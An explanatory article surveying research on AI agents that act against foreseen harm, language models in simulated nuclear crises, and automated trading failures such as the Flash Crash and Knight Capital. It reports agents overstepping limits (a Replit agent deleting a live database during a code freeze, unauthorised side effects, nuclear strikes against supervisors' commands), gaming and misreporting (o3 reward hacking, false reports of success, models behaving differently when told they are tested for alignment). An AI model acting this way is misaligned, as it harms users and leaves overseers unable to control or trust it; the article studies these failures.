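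Zhou and colleagues then showed some of the models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, including many for which they answered "stop" when asked; these made up more than four-fifths of the harms they carried out. The agents often wrote the warning in their own reasoning. In one run, the agent wrote that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, booked the scan and reported success without mentioning the danger. The later DeepSeek version wrote down the conflict before doing the harm in 81–87% of its harmful runs.

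These look like failures to weigh a prediction, similar to the Uber car's suppressed braking, except that no engineer wrote a rule that made the agent continue. Models running without reasoning failed at an earlier step. In 98.8% of its harmful runs without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never mentioned the fact about the person. Even when asked directly, models without reasoning often answered that harmless bookings should be stopped too.

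Some of the apparent indifference may be closer to forgetting. The researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact about the person was on the site it was using, but in only 2–14% if the fact had appeared earlier in an email. The agents also ignored spending limits they had read on screen at least as often as they ignored safety limits, so their failure to apply what they had read was not limited to safety. Zhou and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

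The leading American models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 never completed the harmful action, and GPT-6.1-sol at its low reasoning setting did so in 3.6% of runs. Their caution also made them finish fewer of the harmless tasks, 78% and 84% respectively, compared with more than 90% for the models in the table. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-6.1-sol was safer but finished only 24% of the harmless tasks, and it usually failed because it ran out of steps.

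### Why a warning may not change the action

A person who concludes that an action is dangerous usually becomes less willing to take it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three models to find out whether the same is true of them. The models judged whether a company's rules allowed an action and, separately, chose an action from a list. The researchers found one pattern of this activity that pushed the judgment towards "block" and another that pushed the choice away from the forbidden action.

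Strengthening the first pattern reliably changed the judgment but had little effect on the choice. At equal strength, it moved the choice only 1.0–3.6% as much as the second pattern did. The information needed to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones was still present while the models were choosing, but it had little influence on what they chose.

The experiment used fairly small models released in 2025, and it measured which action they preferred rather than what they did over a long task. Still, it offers a plausible explanation of how agents came to make bookings against their own advice. It also suggests that training a model to recognise danger better may not make it act more safely.

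Developers cannot assume that a model that gives safe answers in conversation will also act safely as an agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models which follow the rules completely in text can take high-risk actions once they have tools. Asking an agent to imagine the outcome before it acts may not help much. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), a study in a simulated household, found that much of the benefit of doing so comes from repeating what the agent already knows. An agent that trusts an optimistic forecast may act when the conditions for the action aren't met.

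### Side effects and irreversible harm

An agent can also complete the user's task but make other changes that the user didn't authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program compared them with the changes the agent made. For instance, an agent exceeded its authorisation if it answered a customer's email but also commented on an internal ticket.

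Across 11 models from early 2026, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would have counted as successes. Outsiders could see about half of the unauthorised changes. Models that completed similar numbers of tasks made unauthorised changes at very different rates, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

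Most of these errors seem to have come from guessing. When a user asked an agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two, the agent's instructions required it to ask which one. In ambiguous tasks like this, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time. With those tasks removed, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test counts breaches of permission rather than damage, and many of the breaches would have been trivial, but some, such as forwarding the wrong email, cannot be undone.

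In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become more careful when more is at stake. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off at a risky point and asked 20 models for the next thought and action. They then altered one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people the action would affect, whether anyone could undo it or whether anyone would review it first. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and a monitor in an intensive care unit in the altered one.

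When the agent could safely do what the user asked, the leading commercial models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases. When any way of fulfilling the request would cause harm, they acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases, and general open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 58–83%. Models that recognised the risk tended to act more safely, but they sometimes still acted unsafely.

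The most important result for fast systems is that 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe when Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to check an action before it took effect. The agents may have become more reckless, or they may have acted as before, since an action that is safe when a person will check it can be unsafe when nobody will. Either way, they failed to make up for the missing supervisor. Other language models judged which actions were safe, and the researchers checked those judgments against human ones.

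### Knowing that the score is not the goal

Developers often train agents on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Reid and colleagues credit this kind of training with much of the recent progress in agents, especially in software. This training also gives the agent a proxy objective, because code can pass its tests without solving the user's problem.

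In June 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that. METR then asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this had followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. When asked, o3 could apparently distinguish a high score from what the user wanted, but it had pursued the score anyway. Its answers afterwards don't prove that it made the same judgment during the task, but they make simple ignorance an unlikely explanation.

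Later models still have the problem. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which uses software to generate risky scenarios for agents, found that attempts to elicit reward hacking from 12 models succeeded nearly 60% of the time. The software designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the result shows how easily someone can elicit reward hacking but gives little evidence of how often it happens in normal use. METR investigated OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

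As with the railway program, better foresight does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because an agent must be fairly good at predicting consequences to work out that reading the scoring software's memory will produce a high score.

### Agents that destroyed live data

Accidents with real data are harder to interpret than tests, because nobody asked the agent beforehand what its actions would do. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. According to Lemkin's public account, it then told him the data could not be restored. He recovered it by returning the database to an earlier state.

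The agent afterwards described its actions as a catastrophic error and a violation of his instructions. This is weak evidence that it foresaw the loss, because a language model can fluently explain any mistake once someone points it out, much as o3 could after its hack. The freeze existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from changing the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

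A similar accident happened in a deliberate test in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Shapira and colleagues had 20 AI researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks, sometimes trying to mislead them. One agent, trying to delete confidential information, damaged the email system without deleting the information. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not.

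The email accident looks like a failure of prediction, since the action did not achieve its purpose. False reports of success are especially troublesome because they hide the warning that Wiener thought a supervisor needs. A supervisor can detect them by checking the database or the mail server directly.

Reid and colleagues note that operators can also build checkpoints into the software around the model, so that a command to delete live data runs only after a person approves it. This protects the data whether the agent failed to foresee the damage or foresaw it and carried on. A checkpoint works only for the actions that someone thought to include, and only while the person approving requests still reads them first.

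## Simulated crises in which machines set the pace

No one has studied a war between automated forces, so claims about how one would unfold rest on analogies and games. The best-known claim comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Foreign Policy* (2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before leaders can step in. He compared this to flash crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard.

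An article from United Nations University describes how such a crisis might happen. One country's software estimates a 70% chance of attack, so its forces take up defensive positions. The rival's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first forecast.

A simple model helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of judgement. Each side sets its readiness to 1 plus g times the readiness it last saw in the other, and both start from zero. If g is 0.8, both sides settle at 5, however quickly they exchange moves. If g is 1.1, readiness grows without limit, reaching about 16 after 10 exchanges and more than 1,100 after 50. Whether the crisis spirals depends on how strongly the sides react, while speed determines how far it has gone by the time someone intervenes. If leaders need an hour to step in, there will have been 10 exchanges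 at six minutes each, or 50 at 72 seconds each.

The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without a way to halt escalation on all sides, human involvement may only delay it. In the model, however, one side's restraint can be enough to halt escalation. If the two sides react with different strengths, readiness settles whenever their values of g multiply to less than 1. But the model assumes that both sides are only reacting to each other, and a country that wants territory may exploit a rival's restraint.

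Countries also have less reason to hurry if their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists speed as one of several risks but argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on such second-strike forces.

### RAND's war game

RAND, a US research institute, tested the idea with a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). In the scenario, China, the United States and US allies such as Japan had equipped their forces with large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation later published an account of the main moves.

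The United States and Japan held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the blockade, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

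RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The published moves only modestly support this. The autonomous missile defences could react faster than any person, but they provoked nothing during the exercises. RAND's account gives more weight to a blockade that the Americans couldn't interpret and to attacks on unmanned craft, which may have seemed low-risk because nobody was aboard. Both could have happened at the ordinary pace of naval operations.

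RAND judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack, which was roughly China's position. The United States and Japan left decisions to people and exposed mostly machines. This arrangement was less likely to cause escalation, but it let China choose when to escalate. A country that fears losing the initiative therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous arrangement.

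RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends games with more scenarios. Different players might have made different choices. Because people played the game, machine speed presumably affected their decisions through the rules and their expectations, without any machine actually outpacing a leader.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can use language models to run a simulated crisis many times with machines making the decisions. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better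 reasoning did not prevent this behaviour, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands.

The most detailed study is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model did the following:

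1. It assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the rival's next move and stated its confidence.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ.

Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Limited nuclear use scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

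| Model | Average forecast error (points) | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games a model played against itself. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. This figure seems to count every option scoring 450 or more, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats against cities or final warnings, so actual use may have been somewhat rarer. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when losing. Their mildest choice, made 45 times, was to return their forces to where they had started.

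### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. It reached 450 in only 17% of them, and its median peak was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time, and its median peak rose to 900. Its rivals had come to predict restraint. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched several tactical nuclear strikes on the next turn, just before the deadline.

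The deadlines were limits of 12 to 20 turns, and each turn waited until both models had finished reasoning. The models were never short of time to think, so this result doesn't show that time pressure makes machines dangerous. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won. On the final turn, even a player with excellent foresight has no later moves to consider, so the rules make it behave like a shortsighted one.

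The deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines mattered.

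The experiment therefore provides evidence about judgement but little about speed. To test speed, researchers would need to keep the models and the scenario the same, vary how quickly moves take effect, and give a human leader a fixed delay before stepping in. Models might also make worse decisions in such a test, since many do badly in games that don't pause while they reason.

Payne's accident rule is closer to Scharre's worry about losing control. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The rival saw only the result. Accidents happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents turned two of its lesser nuclear moves into all-out war. It had called one of these moves "controlled" and "strictly limited". Gemini chose the third all-out war deliberately.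 Such accidents would be dangerous at any speed, but a slower crisis would give the two sides more time to explain them.

### Good forecasts without restraint

Claude predicted its rivals best and also reached the nuclear threshold most often. Its forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action 66% of the time and showed almost no overall bias. It used this skill to win. At low levels of escalation, it usually did what it had announced, which built trust, but at higher levels it usually acted more severely than it had announced.

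Claude also recognised the danger of what it was doing. In one game against itself, it wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral and that any further escalation risked catastrophe, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In another, against Gemini, it recognised a similar spiral and backed off. Recognising the danger did not always stop it from escalating, much as office agents booked sessions they had identified as harmful.

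The forecasts were also least reliable at the most critical moments. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. It noted that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behavior, but still predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won the game. Threats seldom made a rival back down, and after a nuclear-level action the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

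### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring rules explain at least part of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat against cities counted only as much as a milder nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so first use made later threats more valuable. Nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. The score was a proxy objective that left out most of what makes nuclear war terrible, a problem Wiener had feared in a machine trained on war games.

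League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

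The analysts ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list. The analysts therefore can't tell whether the goals or the lists made the difference, and they propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out. Others blame the models' training text, which they think contains far more about coercion than about backing down. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who has run war games with language models, told Futurism, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". The first two versions of League and Dawson's game suggest that models can de-escalate when the game doesn't reward winning.

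One sentence can change a model's answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, and collected 12,800 answers. Average willingness was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model became less willing, and one version of Gemini fell from 26.8 to nearly zero.

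The extra sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. On average, the relative weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly change. Chupilkin warns that the low scores don't show that the models are safe for military use. The scores do suggest that a model's behaviour in a war game, where it has nothing real to lose, may depend on whether it thinks someone is testing its values.

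*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English and asks whether other languages might encourage more restraint. League and Dawson also found that models sometimes repeat history without responding to the game. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before, which means the model playing France wasn't predicting the consequences of its move.

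### People escalate too

People also escalate in war games, so a game in which machines escalate isn't enough to show that they have worse judgement. League and Dawson note that war games give human players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. A fair test has to put people and machines in the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. An early version of the paper reported considerable agreement between the experts and the models. Summaries of the later version emphasize the differences more, reporting that the models could be more aggressive and that they reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have been more restrained than Payne's models.

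Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, including a dispute over Greenland and a crisis over Taiwan. The models and students received the same briefings and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second, after the players had seen the first round's results.

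Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students' increase was moderate, and Gemini's and Claude's were the largest. Some of the rise may have been a reasonable response to a worsening situation, and students are not national leaders. The models mostly cited stability and cooperation to justify their choices, even as their actions became more severe, so a supervisor who read only their explanations could miss the change.

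No country has used nuclear weapons in a real crisis between great powers, which gives a more reassuring picture of human judgement. But Payne points out that this record covers only about 80 years, and all the crises we can study ended without nuclear use. Human restraint may be more fragile than the record suggests, and luck may explain part of the record.

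## Investigations of trading failures

Scharre's idea of a flash war draws on a stock market crash that investigators could reconstruct almost trade by trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No news about the economy or the companies explained the fall.

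### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. Their findings, released in September 2010, form part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The staff traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

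A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's market trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' timeline, given here in New York time.

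| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling in a market that is already volatile and short of buyers |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls rapidly |
| Just before 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they bought earlier, and the price drops further |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
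| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

High-frequency traders bought many of the fund's contracts at first, which slowed the fall. The 16 busiest such accounts made about a third of all E-mini trades that week, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they sold, often to one another, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato.

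The pause came from a fixed rule in the exchange's software, which stops trading when it calculates that a chain of waiting orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause. The fall ended with the five-second pause, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause ended it. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them while the price was rising.

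Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many ordinary investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share drops to a chosen price. These orders were triggered when there were hardly any buyers, and the shares sold at whatever price was available.

### Volume as a stand-in for capacity

The fund's program used trading volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb. This is usually sensible because a busy market can absorb a large order more easily than a quiet one. On 6 May, volume was a poor measure because much of it consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

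The program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45. If it kept to its 9% target, the market was trading roughly 29,000 contracts a minute, about five times the average of about 5,900 over the three previous days. Meanwhile, the buy orders waiting in the market had almost disappeared. At the earlier average, the program would have needed more than two hours to finish, but the regulators found that it took about 20 minutes.

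Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, concluded that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*). To absorb the order, the market needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds, and trading volume doesn't measure how many such buyers there are.

The program also sold more when trading volume rose, and each contract it sold added to that volume, as did every resale. This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Kyle argues in the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the reselling sped up the fund's sale and so probably pushed the price down further.

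### A worked example of the feedback

A toy model shows how strong this feedback could be. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out prices altogether. Let q(t) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, and B the trading that would take place without it. Each contract sold adds m contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and all the resales that follow. Then

q(t+1) = 0.09(B + m·q(t))

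Suppose B is 6,000 contracts a minute, close to the average for the previous days, and the program has 75,000 contracts to sell.

| Trading added per contract sold (m) | Sales per minute settle at | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reselling) | 593 | 126 minutes |
| 5 | 982 | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 5,400 | 22 minutes |
| 12 | no limit | 14 minutes |
| 15 | no limit | 10 minutes |

Each contract sold in one minute causes the program to sell another 0.09m in the next. If 0.09m is below 1, sales settle at 0.09B/(1 − 0.09m). If it is above 1, which happens when m exceeds about 11, sales grow until the program runs out of contracts.

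Runaway growth is hard to reach. Once sales settle, the program has set off a fraction 0.09m of all trading, which is 90% at m = 10. Nobody has shown that this happened on 6 May, when many people had their own reasons to trade. But the feedback can do harm well below the threshold. Going from no reselling to m = 5 shortens the sale by more than a third.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes a fuller simulation, with prices and many trading programs, in which a distressed seller limits its orders to a share of recent volume. For a given interval between orders, crashes almost never happened when that share was below a critical level. Spacing the orders further apart also made crashes rarer. In the toy model, a seller who aimed at 4.5% of volume would double the threshold for m to about 22. The fund might therefore have done much less harm by using a smaller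 percentage in its rule, even with the same flawed proxy. People can work out such a percentage before they start a program.

### Disputes over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently during the crash. They used confidential records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. They classified the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price.

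While the price was falling, the relationship stayed statistically the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for the market makers. The high-frequency traders' usual pattern could still do damage in unusual conditions. On ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases that accept a seller's waiting offer, but 58% of those made just before the price went up. The price was on average slightly higher a second after they bought, so their programs, or the people who tuned them, were good at anticipating the next second. When prices were collapsing, the same skill meant selling ahead of the next drop. The trading records don't show whether any of the programs had a way to recognise a collapse.

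The data also omit orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show traders withdrawing their offers. The study isn't independent of the official account either, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the study.

Its strongest finding is that long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought in the minutes before the low, while high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. Arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell something equivalent in another, filled most of the gap. Kyle concludes that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused the crash or prevented it.

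Normally, arbitrageurs who buy E-minis from a large seller quickly sell SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so the seller in effect reaches buyers in both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* argues that this link broke, leaving the seller with only the buyers in the E-mini market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that seconds before the crash, prices drifted unusually far apart between the E-mini and SPY, and between exchanges for the 31 index shares that crashed hardest.

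Such a warning comes too late for a person to do much, but a program could stop selling within seconds. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen hopes a similar measure could give investors several minutes to prepare. One crash is not enough to show how often the signal would give false alarms, and the two researchers call their evidence suggestive.

They also found that the sale hurt the fund itself. When the gap was widest, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. The fund sold most of its contracts after the link between the two markets broke, and the researchers estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The program therefore failed even by a narrow financial standard, because its proxy didn't include the price the fund would get.

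Others doubt that the fund's sale mattered much. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts an analysis by Nanex, a market-data company, which found that the program never demanded an immediate sale and sold mostly after the price had hit bottom. The regulators' figures also show that most of the selling came after the bottom, but the 35,000 contracts sold on the way down were still nearly six times what the intermediaries would hold. Menkveld and Yueshen dispute that the program never demanded an immediate sale, because they found that half the fund's orders were market orders, which take the best price available. Eric Hunsader of Nanex told Euromoney that he instead blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds.

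CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. This defence relies on trading volume, as the program did, and volume was misleading because resold contracts raised the total and made the fund's share look small.

In 2015 the US government blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. Fortune (2016) reported that Aldrich and colleagues, after examining the market millisecond by millisecond, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash. Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). His admission was part of a settlement and doesn't establish how much his orders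 contributed to the crash.

Most of these accounts are compatible, and in all of them the fund's program followed its users' instructions. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that an unsettled market and a large sale carried out in an especially disruptive way were enough to produce the crash. It is still uncertain why buyers vanished in that particular minute.

### Knight Capital

A trading program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

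Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved the counter and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it should stop.

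The first signs came on 1 August at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Before the opening, Knight had also received 212 customer orders for the opening auction. Once trading began, the faulty code filled them over and over. In 45 minutes the router sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

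Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions appeared in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades came from.

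The staff then made things worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction too. The staff's guess was reasonable, but they were wrong about how their own system would respond, and they were testing the guess in a live market. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

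In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks lost the firm nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data to produce real price quotes. Knight fixed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Correcting a machine between failures, as engineers did with airbags, works less well when people fix only the fault that just occurred.

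### A software error and a wrong objective

Knight's router sent orders nobody had asked for, whereas the fund's program worked as instructed, so the two failures call for different remedies. The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented Knight's loss, as could a control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Neither check would have found a fault in the fund's program, which received an order to sell 75,000 contracts and sold them all at close to the intended rate. To find that fault, someone had to ask what would happen if volume rose for a bad reason.

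In both failures, the program lacked the one piece of information that would have made it stop. Knight's program lacked the number of shares already bought, and the fund's lacked the price. A working counter would have been enough for Knight, and a price limit would at least have made the fund's program stop selling at very low prices, so neither program needed a sophisticated understanding of markets.

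This distinction is harder to apply to learned models, because investigators may have no specification to compare the program's behaviour against. If a trained trading program sold during a market collapse, they might not be able to tell whether it had made an error or had learned what its makers rewarded.

### Later flash events

On 15 October 2014, prices in the market for US government bonds, one of the largest in the world, rose sharply and then fell within minutes. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds, which moves in the opposite direction to their price, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, quotes the official report, whose investigators found no "clear, single cause" even though they had data on individual participants. She argues that such events can come from the interaction of many programs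 and people, even when none of them malfunctions. If so, testing each program on its own won't prevent them.

Fast programs can also react to false information. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. Selling was a sensible response to the message, but the programs sold too quickly to check it.

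The fund's mistake recurred in a new form during the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025. Prices were falling after President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had bet with borrowed money, and exchanges use programs that automatically close such bets when the trader's collateral loses too much value. Over about a day, these programs closed more than $19 billion of bets. The forced sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more forced sales.

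On Binance, the largest exchange, some traders had put up as collateral a token called USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar. Its price fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued the collateral at Binance's own price, which was no longer a good proxy for its value, and closed traders' positions as a result. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. It also said that the general low in prices came before the token's fall. If so, the faulty valuation can't have caused the wider crash.

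Researchers have counted thousands of price jumps that last only milliseconds and are much smaller than the famous crashes. These jumps show how high-speed markets usually behave better than the crashes do.

### Trading programs that learn

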